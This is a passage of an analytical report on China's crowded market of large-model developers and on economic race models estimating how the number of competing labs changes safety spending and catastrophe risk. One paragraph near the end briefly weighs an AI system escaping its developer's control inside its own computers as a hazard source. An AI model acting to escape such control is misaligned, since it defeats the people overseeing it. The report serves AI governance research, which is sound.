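# How competition among many closely matched AI developers affects safety: the case of China

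## How crowded is China's model market, and how close are its developers?

A large AI model is a computer program, trained on vast amounts of text, code and images, that can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Training a model costs money before the model earns any, and so does safety work, because finding and reducing the harm a model could do takes computing power, staff and time. How much safety work a company does depends partly on its rivals. A company can delay a release for a month and lose little if nobody else has a comparable model, but it may lose customers if ten rivals have one. Having that many rivals may also make it more anxious to protect its reputation. Researchers in economics and AI governance have not settled which pressure is stronger. China is an obvious place to look for evidence, because about a dozen companies there train large models of broadly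 similar ability, while fewer companies lead in the United States, and because the Chinese state vets public AI services before they open.

A *developer* is a company or institute that trains its own large model, so a firm that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model is not one. Developers are at *near parity* when their best models are so similar in ability that customers lose little by switching. Many Chinese developers release *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds) anyone can download, run and modify. Customers who don't want to run a model themselves buy access over the internet, usually paying by the *token*, a unit of text that is often part of a word.

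### Who trains models in China

Four of the developers are internet companies with large businesses outside AI. Alibaba, best known for online shopping, trains the Qwen models. ByteDance, which runs the video app Douyin, trains the models behind Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot, and sells access to them through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine. Tencent, which owns WeChat, offers the Yuanbao chatbot, and the search company Baidu offers Ernie.

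Five more are specialists: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, maker of the GLM models), MiniMax and StepFun. Their businesses differ considerably. StepFun, for instance, supplies models to phone makers such as Honor and OPPO and does not compete for the mass consumer market.

Chinese companies from other industries are also training language models from scratch, including the game studio miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash doing the same.

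Some developers have left the market. Investors used to call six start-ups the "AI tigers", but two have since changed course, according to Caixin's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). 01.AI stopped training foundation models (the large general models that products are built on) in mid-2024 and turned to software for particular industries. Baichuan began to scale back its foundation-model work at the end of that year to focus on healthcare. The other four, Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun, stayed in the market.

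The official registers make the field look far larger than it is. A company must put a generative AI service through a state procedure before the public can use it, and Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 of the resulting records, up to November 2025. These records do not represent thousands of developers, or even hundreds of independent ones. One of the two registers Qian used lists single functions, such as a video generation tool, so a large company appears in it many times. The other mixes firms that train a model from scratch with firms that fine-tune an open-weight model (train it a little further on their own data) and firms that deploy somebody else's model unchanged. It showed a surge of such deployments about three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

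Subsidies also inflate the count. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward for getting a model filed from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025, and Qian warns that some entries may reflect the subsidy more than any technical advance. Many other entries are narrow models, such as CivilGPT from an engineering college at Tongji University. The registers also undercount, because every version of a DeepSeek model shares one entry. They are therefore a poor guide to how fast the leading dozen developers release new models, which matters more for safety than the number of specialized models such as hospital chatbots.

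### How close the models are

The most widely quoted independent scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines the results of nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter. In the version introduced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model, with 46. According to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), the next open-weight models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, both with 32. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored higher than both, with 36.

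Three American developers were within 8 points of one another, and three Chinese developers were within 14. Taken at face value, this contradicts the usual account, in which Chinese developers are the more closely matched group.

The usual account did fit the first part of the year. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed Moonshot and Xiaomi at 54, ahead of DeepSeek at 52, with the leading American models between 57 and 60. Xiaomi makes phones and cars, so its tie with Moonshot suggests that the field was quite open. A ranking from about the same time, reposted in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, put six Chinese developers within seven points of each other, from Alibaba at 57 to MiniMax at 50. In August, Willison (2026) noted that a Qwen model with only 27 billion parameters had come within a point of GLM-5.2,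 which has 753 billion, and of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion.

By then Moonshot had moved ahead of most of the others. Its Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2. The whole Chinese field was near parity in the spring, but since the summer that better describes the developers behind Moonshot. Even this description needs some care, because Flash is DeepSeek's lighter line and a comparison of open-weight models leaves out closed ones such as Alibaba's Qwen Max series, which had topped the Chinese list a few months earlier.

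The gap to the American leaders is harder to measure because it changed with the test. The best open-weight model trailed the overall leader by 3 points under the previous version of the index and by 12 under the October version. For the October version, Artificial Analysis replaced many public questions with private ones, which developers cannot train on, and gave more weight to long practical tasks. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, cautions that a difference between versions may come from the tests as much as from the models.

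Chinese developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, but that would not explain the whole gap, because their models do not do badly on every private test. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7 per cent. Weakness at particular kinds of long task probably accounts for part of the gap. Raschka also points out that the index consists mainly of English text tasks. That makes it an indirect guide for a Chinese bank choosing a model to answer customers in Chinese.

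The gap is short when measured in time. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps its own index, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American closed model 93 days after that model did, but still trailed the current leaders by 11 to 12 points. The 93-day lag and the 11-to-12-point gap are compatible because the leaders gain many points in three months.

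American developers plainly race each other too. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counts six developers with a model above 50 points in July, up from two in early June. Four of the six were American (Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 kept first place with 60 points, but its lead over the next-best model shrank from four points to one when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. At the very top, American developers have lately been closer together than Chinese ones. The difference between the countries is one of degree. China has perhaps twice as many companies seriously training large models, and more of them are in a middle group whose ranking a single good release can change.

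### How the market divides

ByteDance's share of China's market for paid access to models over the internet, known as "model as a service" (MaaS), hardly changed in 2025. Counted in tokens, it was 49.2 per cent in the first half and 49.5 per cent for the full year. Close scores should make customers more willing to switch, and KrASIA's *How ByteDance’s Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market* observed that a software company can in principle replace one model with another by changing a few lines of code. But models with similar test scores can still be unequal choices for a customer whose data, software and contracts are already with one cloud provider.

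*Market concentration* means how much of a market a few firms hold. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. Ten equal firms have 10 per cent each, so the index is 10 × 10² = 1,000. Three equal firms give about 3,333, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Squaring gives large firms disproportionate weight, so a market with dozens of sellers can still have a high index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same figure. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

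Doubao is far ahead of the other consumer apps. It had 419 million monthly users in September 2026, compared with 158 million for Qwen and 123 million for DeepSeek, according to figures from the analytics firm QuestMobile reported in *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026). Between June and September, Doubao gained users while Qwen and DeepSeek lost them. In June the three had 382 million, 167 million and 130 million, according to the QuestMobile ranking in *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

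User numbers cannot be used directly in the index because many people have several apps. The three totals add up to 700 million, but all dedicated AI apps together reach only 546 million people. Counting uses instead avoids this double counting. Those 546 million people opened AI apps 88.2 times each on average in the month, and Doubao's users opened Doubao 72.0 times, which gives Doubao roughly 63 per cent of all uses. The same calculation gives DeepSeek about 17 per cent.

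The leader in paid access depends on which models are counted. Caixin reported a 37.5 per cent share for ByteDance in the first half of 2025, and the latest figure, from the market research firm IDC, is 45.1 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026. Alibaba cites the same IDC study to advertise first place, with 46.6 per cent. 钛媒体's *火山和阿里MaaS“双第一”的虚与实* explains that ByteDance leads the market as a whole, which includes the lucrative business of generating video, while Alibaba leads in language models. Z.ai is second in language models with 10.6 per cent, and ByteDance is third with 10.2 per cent. The article estimates that about 89 per cent of ByteDance's revenue in the whole market comes from outside language models, while about 87 per cent of Alibaba's comes from language models.

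Yicai Global (2025) put ByteDance's share of tokens in the first half of 2025 at 49 per cent, Alibaba's at 27 and Baidu's at 17, for a total of 93 per cent. For the wider AI cloud computing market in 2025, 新浪财经's *IDC：2025年中国AI云市场规模达到684亿元* (2026) listed Alibaba with 29.7 per cent, ByteDance with 14.7, Baidu with 8.2 and Huawei with 7.9.

| Market | Largest shares (per cent) | Concentration index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
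|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal firms | 10 each | 1,000 | 10 |
| Three equal firms | 33.3 each | 3,333 | 3 |
| Consumer AI apps, by uses, September 2026 | Doubao about 63, DeepSeek about 17 | at least 4,200 | 2.4 or fewer |
| Paid access, by tokens, first half of 2025 | ByteDance 49, Alibaba 27, Baidu 17 | 3,419 to 3,468 | 2.9 |
| Paid access, by revenue, first half of 2026 | ByteDance 45.1, Alibaba about 25 | at least 2,670 | 3.7 or fewer |
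| Language models only, by revenue, first half of 2026 | Alibaba 46.6, Z.ai 10.6, ByteDance 10.2 | 2,388 to 2,704 | about 4 |
| AI cloud computing, 2025 | Alibaba 29.7, ByteDance 14.7, Baidu 8.2, Huawei 7.9 | 1,228 to 1,540 | 6.5 to 8 |

The ranges allow for small firms whose shares IDC did not publish. The lower end is the result if those firms are tiny, and the upper end is the result if they are as large as they could be without overtaking the smallest firm in the row.

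A dozen developers share a market that is about as concentrated as one with three or four equal firms, and the consumer part is even more concentrated. Of these markets, only the broad cloud market is anywhere near as crowded as the list of developers suggests. Government bodies and large companies also often run models on their own machines, and many sellers compete for that business. CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026) describes this market as far more fragmented than the public cloud.

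A platform's share also differs somewhat from a developer's share. KrASIA's *Who leads China’s AI cloud race?* pointed out that ByteDance's token count includes other companies' models that run on its cloud and leaves out what Douyin and Doubao consume internally. SiliconFlow, fourth by tokens in 2025, mainly hosts models that others have trained. The number of rivals with a comparable model is probably a better measure of the pressure on a developer deciding whether to delay a release. The shares are more useful for judging who has the revenue to pay for safety work and how many firms a regulator must deal with to reach most users.

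### What keeps the field crowded

Two giants take most of the revenue, but several things have slowed them from driving out the rest. Foreign accounts mention public money most often. Besides the rewards for filing, Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for large foundation models, and several cities give out vouchers for computing power. Qian thinks such sums are large enough to affect where companies settle and whether they file. However, they can hardly keep a leading developer in business. Z.ai lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, and a reward of 5 million would have covered about 0.2 per cent of that.

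Investment by provinces matters more. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes more than thirty provincial governments, each with its own capital and preferred firms. These governments sometimes back companies in other provinces. Anhui's AI plan cites regional competition as the reason for the province's investments. According to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the central government concentrates its heavy financial support on big semiconductor companies and keeps the software field open, so China has few chip companies and many model developers.

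The platforms have their own cash. 钛媒体 estimates that Alibaba earned about 2.7 billion yuan from paid model access in the first half of 2026, and Alibaba's AI cloud and computing division took in 48.4 billion yuan in the June quarter alone. Such a company can keep training models that earn little because customers who come for the models also rent its computers.

Specialist developers have no such financial support and have turned to the stock market. Z.ai and MiniMax filed to list in Hong Kong in December 2025, and both have since listed. Z.ai's loss in the first half of 2025 was twelve times its revenue, and MiniMax lost about 3.6 billion yuan in three quarters. Private investors were unlikely to keep funding losses of that size for long.

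Entering the market is also cheap by industry standards. The bank UBS estimates that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones (Li, 2026, *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*). DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish research and release weights. Other teams build on their designs and engineering, so a newcomer such as Xiaomi does not have to repeat several years of experiments.

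Researchers who change employers can take with them knowledge that published papers leave out. Lin notes that the whole frontier industry is within a two-hour flight and that ByteDance and Tencent have recruited researchers from rivals with offers in the millions. Tencent also hired its chief AI scientist from OpenAI. Lin counts this poaching, along with price cuts and rivalry between provinces, as a form of involution (*neijuan*), the Chinese term for competition so intense that firms spend more and earn less without any gaining ground. Because staff move so easily, a lead based on know-how will not last long.

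Developers that lose customers don't always leave the race. Monthly users of Moonshot's Kimi app fell from 36 million in November 2024 to 9.67 million in September 2025, as the platforms spent heavily to win users. Moonshot responded by putting 80 per cent of its effort into basic model research, and a year later it had the best open-weight model in the world. 01.AI and Baichuan faced similar costs but left the race.

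The need for computing power may eventually reduce the number of competitors more than competition for users has. In 电子产品世界's *中国MaaS市场实现近9倍增长* (2026), IDC analyst Hong Wanting says that cloud companies, model developers, telecom operators and firms that specialise in running other people's models are all still entering the market for paid access to models, which grew almost tenfold in a year to 10.6 billion yuan. Hong argues that talent and capital can close a gap in model ability, but that securing a large, cheap supply of computing takes years of investment and good relations with suppliers. On this view, fewer companies will control the supply as use grows, and developers without their own computing will have to license their models to those companies. These developers could still train models, so the number of developers might fall more slowly than the number of firms that sell to customers.

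## Does adding competitors make a race more dangerous?

Economists who study AI safety often model competition as a race. Several developers want to reach a powerful technology first, precautions slow them down, and a disaster at any one of them would hurt them all. Each may cut safety because its rivals do or might, until all are less safe than if they had decided together. This is usually called a *race to the bottom*. In these models, two competitors are generally more dangerous than one, but the effect of adding a third or a tenth differs from model to model.

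### Ability, safety and the size of the lead

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has an ability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

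A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's ability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Lowering safety also makes the team's AI more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

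The number of teams affects only the downside of cutting safety. A cut raises a team's chance of winning by as much against nine rivals as against one, but with nine rivals the team is much less likely to be the one whose safety matters. Doubling the number of teams halves the precautions each one takes.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know every team's. The probabilities of disaster below come from their formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2, so the spread of ability is twice the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

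| Teams | Nobody's ability known (per cent) | Own ability known (per cent) | Everyone's ability known (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 3 | 33 | 50 | 53 |
| 5 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| 10 | 80 | 82 | 82 |

Ignorance is safest in every row, although it helps much less when there are many competitors. The order of the last two columns can change when enmity is low.

Once every team's ability is public, only the top two teams affect the outcome. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It prefers to stay behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader can take precautions up to that level without losing the race. When e = 1, the leader's AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster if the lead is 0.8,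 and a 90 per cent chance if the lead is 0.1.

In this model, the number of teams matters only because having more teams makes a narrow lead more likely. With n teams, the average lead is μ/(n + 1), or a third of μ with two teams and an eleventh with ten. Two evenly matched developers would be more dangerous than ten with a clear leader, and adding an eleventh developer far behind the others would not change the danger. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) likewise notes that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) uses a different model and finds that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike.

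Even in the original model, adding teams does not always add danger. Teams that don't know anyone's ability take full precautions if skill matters so much that μ is at least en. Another team therefore adds no risk unless it pushes en above μ. With e = 0.5 and μ = 2, for example, up to four teams can compete without any risk.

The effect can reverse if teams know only their own ability. With e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 19 to 44 per cent when μ = 2, but lowers it from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent when μ = 5. Only low-ability teams take risks in this version, and adding teams makes it less likely that a low-ability team wins.

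Enmity can reflect how much a team loses when a rival wins, even if the teams don't hate each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a promise by firms to donate much of any enormous profit to good causes. If the winner gives half of the prize to causes that the losers value fully, the gap between winning and losing shrinks by half, which affects safety as much as halving e. A leader with a given lead can then take twice as many precautions, up to complete safety. The same reasoning should apply to any market in which the losers keep a good part of the business.

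### Splitting the same resources among more firms

The Armstrong model leaves out developers' budgets. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. Safety lowers the chance that AGI, once built, ends in catastrophe. In the model, if a government broke one large firm into several without changing the industry's total resources, each new firm would put a larger share into speed. AGI would then arrive sooner and be more likely to end in catastrophe.

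Their model also has a critical market size, the number of firms at which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms in the race. Firms still race when there are more than this.

An example with invented numbers may make this easier to understand. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, that a catastrophe costs every firm 300, and that the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent. Building AGI is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so a firm without rivals would not build it. But if a rival is about to build an equally dangerous system, a firm that stays out can expect −0.3 × 300 = −90, which is worse than building first. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda giving the same explanation, that firms race "because other firms are racing."

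Two other recent models include a version of this argument. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) finds that ruin does not affect the choice between moving first and moving second, because it hits both players either way. Tan concludes that the race stops only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves, and derives how much private liability this would take. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that remain exposed to risk even after they stop advancing. In this case, raising risk everywhere prolongs the race, because firms already in severe danger have little future left to protect. Only risk that grows as the technology advances gives them a reason to stop.

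In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. If the number of firms is below the critical size, the extra resources also leave room for safety work and reduce the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, but above that size they increase the chance. The computing vouchers and provincial investments that support Chinese developers could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous. Nobody knows which, because the answer depends on unknown quantities such as the value of AGI and the chance of disaster.

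The assumption of a fixed pool only partly fits China. Computing power is scarce, so the model's logic applies if twelve developers share a supply that three could have used. But Xiaomi and Meituan presumably pay for their models with profits from phones and deliveries, so their arrival enlarged the pool, a case that the model's result on fragmentation does not cover.

### What a developer demands for waiting a month

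The effect of one more developer is easiest to calculate in the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. The paper follows developers through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer always spends 5 per cent of its computing power on safety and decides how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future of them all.

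Slower AI development gives safety research time to catch up. Gan calls this benefit the *value of a month*, V. It is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the hazard, added up over the whole takeoff period. In the main calibration, V rises with the industry's speed. Developers therefore speed up until V is just large enough to deter them from going faster, and the model's results depend on how large V must be to do so.

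If one of N developers moving at the same pace arrived a month later, it would gain V/N, because it is responsible for only 1/N of the industry's hazard.

The delay hurts the developer in two ways. First, money received later is worth less, by r = 0.25 per cent a month at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. Second, the developer is less likely to win Π, the prize for commercial leadership. In Gan's contest, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is about 2.718. With κ = 0.075, the odds improve by about 8 per cent.

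A developer that is level with its rivals wins with probability 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that probability by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). To compare this loss with the other quantities, we multiply it by the value of winning, Π, and divide by what the developer can expect to own if there is no catastrophe. That expected value is Π/N + B, where B is the value of the business it keeps whether or not it wins. The result is κ(N − 1)/N × Π/(Π + NB).

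The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying everything by N gives the hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

The term Nr grows with N because a developer that bears only one Nth of the danger needs the danger to fall N times as much to make up for the same wait. In the second term, N − 1 is the number of rivals a developer can take the prize from, and Π/(Π + NB) is the prize as a share of everything the industry would own. This share falls as developers join, since each brings its own business, but N − 1 rises faster. If every developer published every finding at once, nobody could get ahead and the second term would disappear. A rule that bound all developers to the same pace would leave only r.

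Gan sets the prize at three times B, which gives these results:

| | Cost of waiting, Nr (per cent a month) | Contest for the prize (per cent a month) | Hurdle (per cent a month) | Computing spent on capability (per cent) | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | none | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| 2 developers | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
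| 3 developers | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50 | 18.0 | 75 |
| 4 developers | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |

Going from a common rule to two developers adds 47 percentage points, by far the largest increase. A third developer adds 22 and a fourth adds 6. A fifth adds nothing, because four developers already spend everything on capability except the 5 per cent reserved for safety. In this version, a country with a dozen developers would be no more dangerous than one with four.

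That depends on Gan's assumption, made for convenience, that newcomers divide the existing hazard and do not add to it. In another version of the model, each developer carries a fixed hazard, however many others there are. The cost-of-waiting term then stays at 0.75 per cent a month, while the contest term is highest with three developers and falls after that. The whole hurdle is about 7.5 per cent for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Each of five developers would therefore race as hard as each of two, but the total danger would be greater because there would be more sources of hazard. Gan finds that total risk rises with each added developer from one to five, but notes that this is a numerical result that the model does not guarantee.

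The number of rivals also changes how they respond to a developer that holds back. Gan shows that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and by speeding up if it is smaller. The threshold is 0 with two developers, so the other developer always slows down too. It rises to 3 with three developers, 8 with four and 80 with ten, so one careful developer among ten would slow the others only if the prize were very large relative to B. Not all race models have this result. According to UChicago Harris, competitors in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues should slow down when one firm credibly commits to safety. Race models also differ on whether ignorance is beneficial. It is in the Armstrong model, but Fudenberg and Koh, whose two-firm model Gan discusses, find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

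Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, and its main inputs are assumptions, so the probabilities are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The 75 per cent probability of catastrophe for three developers at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that three racing developers would spend half their computing on capability, then chose κ to produce that answer. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the hurdle for three developers falls from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent a month. Below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ can reproduce the assumed spending. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 per cent, although they ask about AI in general, not a race at full speed.

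### Why more players can mean more caution

Mattias Polborn, one of the three economists behind the fixed-pool model, had reached a nearly opposite conclusion a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models N players who each choose how loosely to restrain their technology. A looser technology is stronger in the competition for a prize, but if any player exceeds a threshold that nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The danger is greatest with two players, and each additional player makes the group more careful.

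All players end up equally reckless in this model. A player that is more careful than the rest gives up some of its chance of winning and makes nobody safer, because the least careful player alone determines the risk. How far they go depends on the player that values winning most. Call the value of the prize to that player v, measured against the loss from a catastrophe, and let α stand for how strongly the contest favours the stronger technology. If risk rises in proportion to looseness, the probability of catastrophe is

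1 / [1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)αv)]

With v = 0.1 and α = 30, this gives 42 per cent for two players, 39 for three, 32 for five and 21 for ten. A less decisive contest, with α = 3, gives 6.7 per cent for two players and 2.6 for ten.

A player with many rivals has less to gain from being slightly more reckless. Its loss from a catastrophe hardly changes because, as Polborn notes, its own death is just as bad however many other players die.

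Gan's and Polborn's models differ less than they appear to. Both contain the same expression for how the temptation to race depends on the number of rivals, (N − 1)v/(N(N + v)), if v stands for Π/B in Gan's case. For small prizes, it falls steadily from N = 2 onwards. The models differ in how much a developer loses by racing. In Gan's main version, one developer's haste adds only 1/N as much to the industry's hazard as the same haste by every developer would, so this loss shrinks faster than the temptation as rivals join. The Armstrong model without information is similar, since a team's lack of precautions matters only if it wins, which happens one time in n. In Polborn's model, a player that goes further than the others creates all the additional risk, and its own loss does not shrink as rivals join.

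Gan's version with a fixed hazard for each developer supports this reading. It keeps the cost constant, and the pressure on each developer falls as developers are added beyond the third. The fall starts after the third developer rather than the second because Gan's prize is large (v = 3), while Polborn's result needs v to be below 1. Total risk still rises because the hazards add up, whereas in Polborn's model only the worst one counts.

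Which assumption is better depends on the kind of disaster. Adding up the hazards makes sense if the danger is that a developer loses control of an AI system inside its own computers, because with twelve developers there are twelve places where this could happen. Polborn's assumption fits better if the danger is that criminals download a model that can help them build a weapon, since the first release of such a model causes most of the harm and the second adds little. Both dangers are relevant in China because many developers there release open-weight models.

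However, applying Polborn's result to a country with many developers has a weakness. The calculation assumes that the added players are no more reckless than the most reckless one already there. In practice, a group of twelve is more likely than a group of three to include somebody unusually reckless, and that one player would set the risk for all. The result also describes the safest outcome the players can sustain, but maximum recklessness by everyone is always another possible outcome, and if α is large enough it is the only one.

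### An experiment with two players

In the models, developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed data from 338, who made 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. Each participant played a company competing against one other company.

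In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2. A winner's risk of losing everything was proportional to how often they had played Unsafe. For a winner who had always played Unsafe, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

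The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent did not play more safely than those facing 60 per cent, choosing Unsafe 56.4 and 55.8 per cent of the time respectively. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour. The researchers later added a group facing a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time.

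Fernández Domingos and Han also explored the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants imitated their opponents. In the most detailed analysis, the odds that a participant would play Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which is like the probability rising from 50 to about 65 per cent. In a simpler analysis, the odds were 2.4 times as high. The mixed-effects analysis they had planned in advance found a smaller effect, just short of statistical significance.

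The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a third higher for a participant who was one step further behind. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the participant's first move (p = 0.113). After participants had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated odds of another Unsafe choice were slightly lower for those further behind. People who play Unsafe also tend to get ahead, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

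Every participant had one rival, so the experiment cannot show how adding a third or tenth competitor would change behaviour. It suggests that people copy a competitor's risky behaviour even when they could lose everything by doing so. A larger group would include more risk-takers to copy, but also more cautious competitors.

### Are Chinese developers in this kind of race?

In the race models, the single large prize is at the frontier, the highest level of ability anyone has reached. Epoch AI measured a four-month gap between the frontier and the best open-weight models, and most Chinese developers are further behind than that.

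In Gan's model, with κ = 0.075, a developer four months behind two level rivals still has a 27 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three were level. In the Armstrong model, it would have no chance unless it cut safety enough to overtake. Gan's model looks more realistic for a business that sells access to AI models, since customers can switch to one released later if it is better or cheaper.

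Askell and colleagues give several reasons why being first may be worth less than it is in the models. Followers can use the leader's research, and they know more than the leader did about what customers want and what regulators will allow. AI development may also have no end point, in which case developers race to stay ahead and nobody wins a final prize. Conditions in China favour followers because DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish so much of their work. Choi and colleagues find that firms may even wait too long, because each wants the others to discover the dangers first.

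Sales in China also suggest that a better model does not win the market. Moonshot's models score highly, but ByteDance and Alibaba still take most of the revenue from paid access. In Gan's terms, κ may be low, which would matter about as much as the number of developers. With three developers, halving κ reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent, while removing one developer instead reduces it to 53 per cent. But nobody has estimated κ for China, and some developers may care more about reaching AGI than about this year's sales.

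Near parity therefore has two opposite effects on safety. It makes overtaking easier, but it also makes overtaking less valuable if customers can switch back just as easily. When everyone's ability is public, the formula for the leader's safety is Δ/e. Closeness reduces the lead, Δ, and e is also lower if losers keep much of their business. If both were halved, safety would not change.

The effect of adding competitors also depends on which developers are racing each other. In the Armstrong model, if the race is worldwide and scores are public, only the top two developers affect the leader's precautions. In October these were Anthropic and OpenAI, both well ahead of Moonshot. The many Chinese developers would then have no effect on those precautions unless one of them reached second place.

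Applied to Chinese developers alone, the same model implies almost no precautions in April, when Moonshot and Xiaomi were level, and many more by October, when Moonshot was well ahead of the other Chinese open-weight developers. The number of Chinese developers hardly changed in those six months, so counting them would not have shown how close the race was. The comparison is rough, because it uses test scores as a substitute for ability in the model.

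Followers probably add less danger than the same number of developers at the frontier would. Part of the hazard in Gan's model comes from training a stronger AI system whose properties nobody yet knows. A Chinese developer that reaches a capability level six months after an American one can learn from the American developer's problems, but only if it wants to and the American developer has disclosed them. A follower that is catching up can also make the leader hurry, an effect that would not appear in the follower's own safety record.

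The models also count only catastrophes that ruin every competitor, which leaves out harms that fall mainly on one company, such as a chatbot giving a customer dangerous medical advice. The developers in Gan's model earn nothing from customers during the race, but companies such as Z.ai and MiniMax have shareholders and need sales now. If their customers are willing to pay for a safer model, or to leave after an accident, a new rival could give these companies a reason to spend more on safety.

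## When does competition raise spending on safety?

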